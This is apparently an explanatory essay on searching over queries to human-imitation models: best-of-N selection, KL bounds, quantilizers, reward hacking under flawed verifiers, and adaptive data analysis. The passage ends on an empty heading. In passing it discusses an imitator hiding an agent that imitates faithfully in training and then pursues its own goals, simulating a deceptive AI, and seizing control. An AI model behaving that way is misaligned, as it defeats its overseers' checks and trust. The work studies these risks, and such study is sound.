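# Adaptive query search against models that imitate humans

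## What is a human-imitation model, and why would anyone search over questions to it?

A human-imitation model, or imitator, is a machine-learning model trained to answer questions as a particular person, or people in general, would. Its input, called a query here, consists of the question and any instructions and context. Engineers already build imitators such as user simulators, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test another system. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, have discussed a more ambitious use, in which people would ask an imitation of a capable and careful expert for advice or research and trust the answers because the expert deserves trust.

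A human-imitation model answers in seconds, so a user can ask it thousands of questions where the real person would answer only a handful. The user can keep only the answers that score well on some measure, or rewrite the question until the scores rise. Answers found this way may differ from those the person would have given.

### Two ways to train an imitator

Both standard methods start from a set of questions that a human has answered. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry on a website about alignment theory, describes one of these methods. The imitator writes an answer, and a second model, the distinguisher, judges whether the imitator or the human wrote it. The imitator scores when the distinguisher judges wrongly. This exposes some failures easily. If the human always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator cannot, the distinguisher only has to check the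 grid. But the imitator is not penalized for a difference that the distinguisher cannot detect. Arbital's example is an imitator that produces photos of cat drawings, as the human does, but with secret messages hidden in the pixels.

The other method does without an opponent. The imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training raises the probability it gave to the answer the human actually wrote. Write h(y | x) for the probability that the human gives answer y to query x, and m(y | x) for the imitator's probability. Training then minimises the average of −log m(y | x) over the recorded pairs, and that average splits in two:

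average loss = average unpredictability of the human's answers + average KL divergence of m from h

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. Only that term depends on the imitator, so the loss is lowest when the imitator copies the human's probabilities exactly, and hiding messages does not reduce it. The drawback, as Arbital notes, is that it is hard to tell when such a model is doing badly in absolute terms. Nobody knows how unpredictable the human is, so a high loss might mean that the human is capricious or that the imitator is poor.

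Both methods are in current use. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing training matches a single recorded response, using either log probability or a similarity reward. Its own method rewards the simulator when a language-model judge cannot tell its reply from the real user's. *DIAL* (2025) combines the two approaches. It fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on anonymised user conversations, then trains it against a distinguisher that guesses after each user message whether the session is real. The aim is to reduce the distinguisher's accuracy to chance.

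Chance accuracy shows only that a simulator fools one particular distinguisher. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators learned to fool each earlier distinguisher in turn, but freshly retrained distinguishers could still detect conversations from earlier stages of training. Chance accuracy also doesn't show what the simulator has copied. *HumanLM* (2026), which includes a benchmark of 216,000 responses from 26,000 users, criticises existing simulators for imitating mostly surface patterns and language style and missing the underlying beliefs and emotions. Such a model might do well on familiar questions but have little basis for answering new ones.

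### What the training guarantees

The training distribution is the set of questions in the training data, with the frequencies at which they occur. A query unlike any of them is off-distribution. Imitation error is the difference between the imitator's answers and the real person's, and successful training makes this error small on average over the training distribution. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) applies standard results on maximum likelihood to show that the log-probability method converges on the expert's own distribution of actions, provided that the class of models being trained contains the expert's policy. That condition is an assumption when the expert is a human and the model is a neural network.

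An imitator can have a low average error and still be wrong often on particular questions. If it answers wrongly one time in a thousand, its errors may fall at random, or it may be wrong every time on the same thousandth of questions. More generally, if the average error is ε, the error within a group of questions that makes up a fraction p of the training distribution can be as high as ε/p, and the average sets no limit on the error for questions that never occur there.

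Something similar holds for the answers to a single question. Suppose an imitator copies the expert perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise writes something she would never write. Its KL divergence from her is about 0.01 nats, which most developers would count as a success. Someone who samples a hundred answers should still expect about one that she would never write, and they will keep that answer if it scores best.

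Errors can also compound when each output shapes the next input. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, review a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator errs at rate ε per step in situations the human demonstrator would have reached, its expected number of errors over an episode of T steps can grow to T²ε when it acts for itself. The imitator has T chances to err, and one error can lead to situations the demonstrator never visited, which may cause errors on up to T further steps. If ε is 0.001 and T is 20, the bound is 0.4 expected errors, compared with 0.02 if errors only added up.

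Cohen and colleagues object that imitation models are usually trained, frozen and then deployed, which assumes that the situations they meet won't change much. Their imitator keeps learning after deployment. At each step, it considers the models of the human demonstrator that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it defers to the human. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, its probability stays bounded when the imitator is in charge. In a toy simulation with about half a million candidate models, the imitator deferred to the human an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps. The proof assumes that the human's true policy is among the candidates, and the method requires a human to be available.

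### Why people want imitators

The first reason to want human imitations is that they could run much faster than a human thinks, and there could be very many of them. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them things, recording what they type and learning the policy of the whole group. It raises the question of whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly AI, and whether this would be safe. A commenter on the post wanted to imitate AI safety researchers and let the imitations solve the safety problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests a modest version of that idea, in which imitators serve as "research assistants" for other alignment work.

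The same work is not optimistic about imitation in the long run, because even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise finds no reason to believe that pure imitation would generalise beyond the capability of the people imitated. This seriously limits imitation as a route to better-than-human work, but the same limit is a safety property and accounts for most of imitation's appeal.

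Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the boldest form of the safety case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well, so it will very probably not do this. In their view, anyone who claims otherwise should explain rigorously how training a model to be indistinguishable from humans could lead to this outcome.

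Cohen and Hutter then answer six such accounts, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger worries that a model might learn roughly how a human plans but miss the limits on that planning, such as how far ahead people plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all the data, and that no human has ever behaved like an unlimited planner in any context. In another account, a hidden agent inside the network imitates faithfully during training so that it can act on its own goals after deployment. They reply that during training such an agent does nothing useful except approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so training should replace the agent with something simpler. They hedge this reply because it depends on the network's architecture.

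In a third account, which bears more directly on queries, an imitator of human text might continue its recent output as if it were the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely to happen by default, though someone could arrange it deliberately. Even then, they say, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors do not know how to take over the world.

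One can object that no human has ever held such power, so history contains no evidence of what people would do with it. I suspect this objection somewhat weakens the claim about control, and the claim about extinction less so.

The argument also doesn't rule out smaller failures. Humans write research plans with subtle flaws, so even an excellent imitator can produce one. The argument also assumes that the imitator imitates well, which its training supports for ordinary questions that nobody chose for their effect on it. The same researchers, joined by two co-authors, are much less comfortable with adding an optimiser. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine agents that pursue a reward while a penalty keeps them close to a purely predictive model. They warn that outcomes can be very bad even if the reward only rarely departs from the designers'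 true aims.

### The warning about optimised problems

On 27 September 2020, Charlie Steiner posted a question titled *What to do with imitation humans, other than asking them what the right thing to do is?* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss alignment theory. He knew of two main ideas. The first was to write software that asks the imitation human for the right thing to do and then does it. The second was to have teams of imitations work together, train a new model to imitate the team, and repeat. Steiner wanted other options, such as querying imitations to train a non-human AI whose way of thinking humans could understand.

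He cautioned that one cannot give the imitations problems that are too weird, or problems "heavily optimized by interaction with the imitation humans", because the imitations are not actual humans and will go off-distribution.

Steiner gives the same reason for both worries, but they are distinct. A weird problem has unusual content. If someone asks the imitation of a chemist how she would manage ten thousand copies of herself, the training data will contain nothing close. The imitator may answer well or badly, but its errors will have no particular tendency to please the person asking. The question might also baffle the real chemist, in which case an accurate imitation would give a baffled answer.

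An optimised problem is one that someone found by trying many versions on the imitator itself and keeping those that produced the responses they wanted. Its wording may look ordinary. It may even belong to the training distribution, as one of the rare questions on which the imitator is always wrong. The imitator's errors on these problems lean towards whatever the selection rewarded. A filter that rejects strange-looking queries would help with weird problems but could miss optimised ones entirely.

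### A team that wants research plans

Suppose a team has a model that imitates an AI safety expert, trained on 20,000 questions from her colleagues and students and her written answers. The team wants research plans that would succeed if someone carried them out, but finding out whether a plan succeeds takes a year or more. So the team trains a second model to predict how a panel of reviewers would rate a plan from 0 to 100. The predicted rating is a proxy score, meaning a measurable score that the team uses to select plans in place of their actual success.

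The team might begin by asking the imitator, in one plain query, how to test whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones, and reading the single plan it returns. Training prepared the imitator for questions like this, which her students used to ask, so the plan should be about as good as one of hers on an average day.

A typical answer may not be good enough, and more answers are easy to generate. So the team samples a hundred answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection (here, N = 100). The query is as familiar to the imitator as before, but the team no longer reads a typical answer. The selected answer might be the plan the expert would write on her best day in a hundred, or it might be a plan she would never write, with features that the scoring model happens to overrate.

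Then someone on the team notices that the wording matters. Adding "assume that you have a large budget" raises the best score from 81 to 84, so the team keeps the phrase. Asking for three pages instead of one raises it again. Appealing to the expert's modesty lowers the score, so the team drops that appeal. The team is now doing adaptive query search, in which each round it rewrites the question based on the scores so far, samples another hundred answers and compares them. After forty rounds the imitator has written 4,000 plans, and the query has become a page of instructions and assumptions that no colleague or student ever sent her.

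No single rewrite looked reckless, and the score has risen throughout. The team may have learned how to ask the expert for her best work. It could equally have found a wording to which the imitator no longer responds as she would, or one that draws out plans the scoring model overrates. The team cannot tell which from the scores alone. It could send the final query to the expert and compare her plan with the imitator's, but that would take up her time, which the team built the imitator to save.

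## What does picking the best of many sampled answers do?

When the team asks its plain question once and samples a hundred plans, only the choice among answers changes. Best-of-N selection can return only plans the imitator wrote, so an answer that the imitator almost never writes can't become common all at once. A short calculation gives the limit on how much more common selection can make such an answer.

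### A ceiling on rare answers

Take any kind of answer that the imitator writes with probability p each time it answers the query. It could be plans with a fatal flaw, or plans that cite a source that does not exist. One sample avoids the kind with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. Selection can return an answer of this kind only if at least one turned up, so

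probability that the selected answer is of this kind ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

The second step holds because the chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. This argument doesn't use the score, so the ceiling holds even if the scoring model is broken or was designed by an adversary.

Suppose that the expert, asked for a plan with references, invents a source in 1 of 100,000 answers, perhaps because she misremembers a title, and that her imitator does so in 1 of 1,000. If the team could sample a hundred answers from the expert and keep the best, that answer would contain an invented source at most 0.1% of the time, compared with at most 9.5% for the imitator. Selection can multiply both rates by about a hundred, which could widen the gap between them from about 0.1 percentage points to more than 9.

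The team would probably not have predicted this. If it checked 500 of the imitator's ordinary answers by hand, it would have a 61% chance of finding no invented sources. The training loss would hardly reveal the problem either, because the flaw adds less than a thousandth of a nat per answer. The flaw in the earlier imitator, which copies the expert 99% of the time, also adds very little to the loss.

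### When selection reaches the ceiling

The 9.5% figure is a worst case, which assumes that any answer with an invented source outscores every answer without one. The actual rate depends on how high answers with invented sources score relative to the others. The calculations below are for an imitator that invents a source in 1 of 1,000 answers, with N = 100.

| Where answers with invented sources rank | Chance that the selected answer has one |
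|---|---|
| Below all other answers | practically zero |
| Evenly across all scores | 0.1% |
| Evenly across the top 10% of scores | 1% |
| Evenly across the top 1% of scores | 6.3% |
| Above all other answers | 9.5% |

If the scoring model looked up every reference, the team would be in the first row, and best-of-N selection would make invented sources rarer than they are in a single answer. If the model predicts reviewers' ratings from the text alone, the team could easily be in a lower row. An invented paper can have exactly the finding the plan needs, while real papers tend to fit less neatly, so a plan based on the invented one may well read better.

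### Measuring selection in nats and bits

Researchers often want one number for how far selection has moved the whole distribution of answers, and they use the KL divergence from the unselected model. To calculate it, rank all possible answers by score and write u for the fraction that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N has u below some value t only if all N samples do, which happens with probability t^N. Its density at u is therefore N·u^(N−1), and this is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer at that rank. The factor is N at the very top and close to zero for most of the range. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over selected answers:

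KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

because log u averages −1/N for the best of N. With N = 100 the result is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. Each doubling of N adds about one bit at most, so best-of-N becomes an expensive way to apply a lot of selection. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, compares it with reinforcement learning, which in tasks such as summarisation typically moved a model around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to go that far.

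Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers give it as an exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples one draws, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The two differ because answers can repeat, and drawing the same output again adds no selection. Long answers are seldom drawn twice, so the formula is nearly exact for them as long as N² times the probability of the most likely answer stays far below 1.

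A bound on KL divergence limits rare failures much less tightly than the ceiling on how much each answer's probability can grow. If the team knew only that the distribution of its selected answers lay within 3.6 nats of the imitator's, the rate of invented sources could in principle have risen from 0.1% to about 62%. Best-of-100 can raise that rate to at most 10%, because it raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of 100.

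### The same guarantee by design

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selector that has this property by construction. Her quantilizer ranks the options in some trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of those at random. Discarding the rest multiplies the probability of each remaining option by at most 1/q. If losses are never negative, the expected loss therefore also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected loss from a draw from the top 10% is at most ten times that from a draw from the whole trusted distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times.

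A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same ceiling, Np, as best-of-N. With q = 0.01, it always draws from the top 1%, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 lands in the top 1% about 63% of the time, and its divergence is about 1 nat less.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, set out when the guarantee is worth having. He splits true performance into the score and a remainder that the score leaves out. The guarantee needs the remainder to average no worse than −k over the human demonstrations, which roughly means that the demonstrators behave acceptably in matters nobody wrote into the score. It also needs a limit c on how far true performance can exceed the score for any single action. The quantilizer's expected performance is then at least

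expected score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. The score may overrate actions without limit here, but it may underrate them only by c. When the limit runs the other way, plain imitation or outright maximisation offers more. When errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation guarantees anything.

Carey also tried the method in three simulated games with misleading scores. In one, a car has to escape from a valley, but the score measures only how far right it is. The quantilizers, neural networks trained on the best-scoring human games, did better by the true measure than agents trained to maximise the score. They clearly beat networks that imitated all the human games only in Hopper, a game about a one-legged robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

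The team's problem is that the imitator may not be a "trusted distribution". If the expert's own answers rarely do harm, a hundredfold increase in that harm may be tolerable. But the team samples from the imitator, so the factor of a hundred also applies to harm the expert would never have caused. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a natural way to build a quantilizer, which is to train a generative model on human actions, sample from it many times and return the top output. With a few samples, the output might be the best insight of a capable biologist's life. With many more, it might come from a biologist more capable than any alive today, or from the model simulating a deceptive AI that poses as a biologist. The post concludes that such a quantilizer can become more powerful only by becoming less safe. One commenter thought this trade-off mattered less than the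 possibility that the training distribution was unsafe from the start.

### Do more samples give better answers?

Even with a limit on bad answers, the best of a hundred plans may not really be better than the best of ten. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained proxy models on its preference labels and used the proxies' scores to select answers. As the number of sampled answers grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell.

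Later work explains the pattern with a single curve, Q(u), which is the average true value of answers at rank u by proxy score. The average true value of the best of N answers is then the average of Q weighted by the density N·u^(N−1), which puts more weight on the top ranks as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives four possible outcomes from the slope of Q at its two ends.

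| True value near the lowest scores | True value near the highest scores | True value of the selected answer as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| rises with score | rises with score | rises throughout |
| rises with score | falls with score | rises, then falls ("reward hacking") |
| falls with score | rises with score | falls, then rises ("reward grokking") |
| falls with score | falls with score | falls throughout |

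The theorem behind this is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates the result. It assumes that true value has a lower and an upper limit, and that stronger selection shifts probability steadily towards higher scores, as best-of-N does. Under these assumptions, the curve has at most one turn. It rises and then declines only if true value falls as the score increases at the very top of the scale. That isn't inevitable, although an imperfect score gives some reason to fear it.

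Even the claim that the curve turns only once seems too strong to hold for every bounded true value. Suppose that a plan succeeds only if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The selected plan then succeeds 40% of the time with N = 1, 61% with N = 3, 5% with N = 50 and 99% with N = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent theorem, consistent with this example, that the best-of-N curve has no more turns than Q. If Q has one peak, so does the curve, and a team can safely stop at the first increase in N that brings no gain.

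Gui and colleagues also ask which kinds of scoring error make Q fall as N grows. They treat the score as true value plus random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are so rare that a higher score still indicates a better answer, and the selected answer's true value keeps rising with N. If the errors have heavy tails, huge ones are common enough that an extreme score is almost entirely luck, and the selected answer's quality falls back to that of an unselected one as N grows. Even normal errors can make best-of-N worse than a random pick if they vary most for the poorest answers, because the highest scores then come from bad answers with lucky errors.

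These problems affect the top of the ranking, which ordinary tests barely sample. If two scoring models agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of true value. This is the earlier ceiling with δ in place of p. A defect in the top 1% can shift the result by at most 5% of the range at N = 5, and by up to 95% at N = 300. A scoring model can therefore rank most pairs of answers correctly and still be unreliable at the N the team uses.

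The evidence is mixed on how often selecting from more answers makes the result worse. Khalaf and colleagues sampled 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and selected among them with small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. In some runs true reward rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, and in others selection hurt from the start. Gui and colleagues studied public sets of answers whose correctness a program can check, and found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. But those sets have only 32 answers per prompt, and performance that is still rising at 32 may fall with more.

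### A robot that selects its next move

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a bad score. The researchers took a robot policy trained on demonstrations and ran it in simulation on 60 task cases, such as placing fruit on a plate or handing over a can while avoiding simulated human hands. Every five control steps, the policy proposed N short sequences of actions, with N from 1 to 75. A verifier predicted the result of each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and picked the highest-scoring one. The researchers then corrupted the verifier but kept the policy and the world it acted in the same. They either added noise of about 10 centimetres to the verifier's predicted object positions, or made its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

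On average, selection helped even with a flawed verifier. Between N = 1 and N = 75, the share of episodes that finished the task without a safety violation rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an uncorrupted verifier, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. The flaws eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible reduction in violations.

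Some task groups did much worse. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with the over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each percentage comes from only 50 episodes, and the researchers chose the group after seeing the results, but a larger run of the same group showed a similar drop, from 77% to 64%. The predicted reward fell too, so this isn't a textbook case of reward hacking. A frying-pan task fits the definition better. With noisy positions, the predicted reward of the selected actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between N = 5 and N = 75, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from just above zero to just below it.

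The most direct evidence comes from a test that held the situations and the candidate actions fixed. Khattar and colleagues discarded every action that the noisy verifier predicted to be unsafe and took the best-scoring action that remained. This rule picked an action that was in fact unsafe at 95 decisions when it chose from the first 5 candidates, and at 161 when it chose from all 75. The larger pool contained more dangerous actions that scored well and that the verifier predicted to be safe, so a filter that relies on the same verifier can't remove them.

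The study isolates scoring error. It does not examine whether a human demonstrator would have taken the candidate actions, so it leaves out the imitator's own errors, which matter just as much to the team with the research plans. Its "perfect" verifier also looks only five steps ahead, which may be why safe completion with that verifier stopped improving at around N = 5.

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies at N = 75. The first, soft best-of-N, picks a candidate at random but favours higher scores, so that one overrated action is not always chosen. Khalaf and colleagues had recommended it for language models. Other researchers penalize candidates whose scores are uncertain. Each pair of figures in the table gives safe completion, then violations. The soft column shows a favourable setting for each flaw.

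| Flaw in the verifier | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |

No one setting was best for every flaw. The researchers also compared the settings on the same episodes that supply these figures, so the table probably flatters the method a little. (Picking the best of several settings by a noisy result is itself a small case of best-of-N.)

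The second remedy refits the relative weights of safety and progress on situations with known true outcomes. It worked well on the human-safety tasks that had gone wrong, where safe completion now rose from 80% to 86% between N = 30 and N = 75. Elsewhere it did little or made things worse. With the under-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 54.2% under soft selection with the original weights to 48.8%. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and both safe completions and violations went up.

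### Selecting again at every step

The ceiling of Np applies to one selection. The robot makes up to 40 selections in an episode, each starting from the situation that earlier ones produced. The team could write its plans in a similar way, by sampling a hundred first paragraphs, keeping the best, sampling a hundred continuations of it, and so on.

The probability ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its steps, so the logarithms of those ratios add up, as do any limits placed on them. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted text, uses this fact to keep the total for a whole answer within a fixed limit. If the team selects once among a hundred complete plans, no plan becomes more than a hundred times as likely as before. If it selects among a hundred candidates for each of ten paragraphs, the factor for the whole plan can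 reach 100^10, or 10^20.

A plan can go wrong gradually, with a small liberty in each of ten paragraphs. If the imitator would take each liberty one time in a hundred, it would write the whole plan with probability 10^−20. Picking the best of a hundred complete plans raises that to at most 10^−18. But if any paragraph with a liberty has a higher predicted rating than any paragraph without one, picking the best of a hundred samples for each paragraph selects a liberty 63% of the time at each step. It selects all ten about 1% of the time, so the team should expect to see such a failure about once in every hundred plans.

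Failures that need only one bad step also become more likely, though the increase is smaller. If the imitator invents a source in 1 of 1,000 paragraphs, the chance of at least one invented source in ten selected paragraphs can be as high as 63%, compared with about 1% for ten unselected ones. This assumes that the rate stays at 1 in 1,000, but errors can compound when each selected paragraph becomes part of the input for the next. In the robot study, under all three flaws, episodes with at least two unsafe actions that the verifier had missed became more common as N grew. MIRI's summary of Taylor's work also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

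Selecting block by block is still attractive because, as Beirami and colleagues note, it generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many samples as selecting among whole answers.

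## What changes when the questions themselves are chosen step by step?

The Np ceiling for best-of-N selection depends on the query staying fixed, but adaptive query search changes the query in every round. The ceiling still applies to the answers within a round, but p is now the failure rate for that round's query, which the search can raise. An imitator that invents a source in 1 of 1,000 answers to the team's plain question might invent one in half of its answers to the fortieth rewrite.

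### A bound that depends on how common the query is

Write P(x) for the frequency of query x in the training distribution and S(x) for the probability that the search ends at x. Let f(x) be the probability that the imitator fails on x, meaning that it gives an answer the expert would not give. Its average failure rate in training is ε, the sum of P(x)·f(x) over all queries. After the search,

failure rate = sum of S(x)·f(x) ≤ ε × (largest value of S(x)/P(x))

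This ceiling has the same form as the earlier one. The two are equal if the team only draws N questions from the expert's old mail and keeps the one with the best-scoring answer, because that makes no question more than N times as likely. With ε = 0.001 and N = 100, the imitator would fail on the chosen question at most 10% of the time.

A rewritten query has no such limit. Suppose a page of instructions like the team's final version would turn up once in 10^12 questions from colleagues and students. If the search is almost certain to end on that page, the ratio is about 10^12 and the bound on the failure rate is a billion, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If nobody would ever send such a page, P(x) is zero and there is no bound, though the imitator may still answer it well.

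### One failure in a million queries

Losing the guarantee would matter little if failures were too rare to find. Suppose the team builds its query from 20 yes/no choices, such as whether to mention a budget and whether to ask for three pages. That makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible queries. Suppose also that the imitator answers as the expert would on all but one of them.

If nothing distinguishes the other queries, the team can only try them in turn, which takes about half a million tries on average, without repeats, to find the failure. Suppose instead that the score rises by one point for every choice that matches the failing query. The team can start by scoring any query, then change one choice at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and undoing those that lower it. Each change settles one choice, so the team reaches the failing query within 21 tries.

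Selecting once among 21 answers makes any given answer at most 21 times as likely, a gain of at most 4.4 bits (21 ≈ 2^4.4). With the same number of tries, the step-by-step search raises the probability of the failing query from one in 2^20 to certainty, a gain of 20 bits.

Random variation in the scores slows the search but doesn't stop it. If the variation had a standard deviation of five points, the team could average 450 scores for each query and settle all 20 choices correctly about 97% of the time. That would take 9,450 answers, still far fewer than half a million.

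The search is this fast only because the score rises gradually towards the failure. Suppose instead that the team knows which choices work together as a group, and the score rises only when every choice in a group matches.

| Choices that must match before the score rises | Most queries the team could need |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 5 | 125 |
| 10 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

In the last row, the score changes only at the failure itself, so the search is as slow as a blind one. An imitator could have many failures of this kind without a team ever finding one. The score can also rise towards a harmless query, where the search stops because no single change improves the score.

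### Guided search and drift

The toy example assumes that the score rises towards the failure. In practice, the score and the failure may be unrelated. In a case of drift, the team's scores might rise because three-page plans really are better, while the query grows less like anything in the training data. The imitator might then make more mistakes, as it would on any unfamiliar query, but the score would not have led the team to them.

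To tell the two apart, the team could write some pages of instructions as unusual as its final query, without looking at any scores, and measure how often the imitator departs from the expert on them. If the imitator fails about as often on these pages as on the final query, the search has only drifted. If it fails much more often on the final query, the score has probably led the team to a weak spot.

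A theorem on simulated conversations shows why the distinction matters. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, study dialogue agents that learn by talking to a user simulator. Let δ_i measure how much the simulator's reply at turn i differs from a real user's, let H be the number of turns, and let R be the largest reward for one turn. The agent's expected total reward with the simulator then differs from its total with real users by at most

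R × (sum of (H − i)·δ_i, for i from 0 to H − 1)

Like Ross and Bagnell's bound on an imitator's errors, this one can grow with the square of the length.

The theorem applies to a fixed agent, and δ is an average over the conversations that this agent would have with real people. Training changes the agent, so it may also change δ. Suppose the simulator differs from people mainly in praising bad edits to a document, which people reject. Then δ is small for an agent that rarely offers bad edits and large for one that has learned to offer them. A developer who measures δ before training can use it to limit the effects of drift, but that measurement is of little use for judging an agent that training has led towards the simulator's errors.

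Wang and colleagues found errors of this sort. Simulators built by prompting alone tended to accept the agent's wrong outputs or reveal the correct answer, which was part of their input. An agent can then earn its reward by getting the answer from the simulator instead of solving the task. Training the simulator on real human conversations improved the agents that learned from it.

A search can also reduce failures, if the score rewards likeness to people. Nair, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*, search for instructions that help a group of language-model agents predict how a user will rate something, or whether people will wear masks in an epidemic. The score is the prediction error on 30 real examples. In each round, the system picks the example that a leading candidate predicted worst and has a language model rewrite the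 instructions. It derived rules for converting the sentiment of a review into a star rating from the errors alone. Nair and colleagues report better predictions than when they optimised only the prompts or only the arrangement of agents. But the search scores every revision on the same 30 examples, so some revisions may work only on those examples.

### Asking the same data too many questions

Statisticians have studied this last problem in detail. An analyst tests a hypothesis on some data and uses the result to choose the next one. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) studied how many questions chosen this way can be answered correctly from one data set. The data set consists of n records drawn at random from a population. Each question is about the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1, and the answer must be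 within a tolerance τ of the true average.

If the analyst fixes all m questions in advance, she can answer them with sample averages and needs only on the order of (log m)/τ² records, so a modest sample suffices for a very large number of questions. If she chooses questions based on earlier answers, exact sample averages are reliable for at most about as many questions as there are records, and one round of adaptation is enough to make them unreliable.

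Suppose an analyst has a sample of 1,000 people, each with a random yes/no outcome and 1,000 random yes/no traits unrelated to it. She asks how often each trait agrees with the outcome. The true answer is always 50%, and nearly all her sample answers fall between 45% and 55%. She then predicts each person's outcome by a majority vote of the traits, reversing the vote of any trait that agreed less than half the time. Her last question is how often this prediction is right. The answer is about 79% in her sample but 50% in the population, because the last question combines the small errors in the first 1,000 answers so that they add up instead of cancelling.

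A team could have a similar effect on an imitator by rewriting a query. Forty phrases might each shift the imitator's answers away from the expert's, by too little for anyone to notice. If each shift raises the query's score, the final query contains all forty phrases.

Dwork and colleagues made answers more reliable by adding random noise to them. Their method uses differential privacy, which a procedure has if the probabilities of its possible results hardly change when any one record changes. An analyst who sees only such results can learn about the population, but not enough about the particular records to tailor a question to their chance features. With n records, and setting aside logarithms and the tolerance, adding independent noise to each answer raises the number of reliable questions from about n to about n². A more elaborate method can answer a number exponential in n, but its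 running time grows with the number of possible records, which is huge when each record has many attributes. Other researchers showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any method that answers more than about n² questions must be this slow.

They also show that an analyst who adapts over r rounds needs about r·(log m)/τ² records, so the number of rounds matters far more than the number of questions in each. By this measure, the team's forty rewrites increase the number of records needed much more than the hundred samples it drew each time.

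A follow-up paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives the analyst free access to one part of the data but restricts her access to a second part, the holdout, which she uses to check her findings. One of its guarantees depends on how short a description can capture everything she learned from the holdout. The same reasoning applies to a search over queries. If all the feedback the team acts on fits into b bits, a fixed search procedure can end at no more than 2^b different queries. Suppose training leaves the imitator's failures in unpredictable places, so that it fails on any query chosen in advance with probability p. It then fails on the final query with probability at most 2^b × p.

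Forty decisions to keep or drop a phrase amount to at most 40 bits of selection, a factor of about 10^12. If the team had drawn the same 4,000 plans from one query and kept the best, the limit would have been 12 bits, a factor of 4,000. The team may use most of the 40 bits on phrases unrelated to any failure. Still, a step-by-step search can reach failures so rare that selecting once among the same number of answers would almost certainly miss them.

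Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle's data competitions as practical evidence that reusing data does harm. Participants repeatedly submit predictive models and see each model's score on a fixed test set. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on new data, and the comparison often shows that the entries had adapted to the old test set.

### When fresh data does not help

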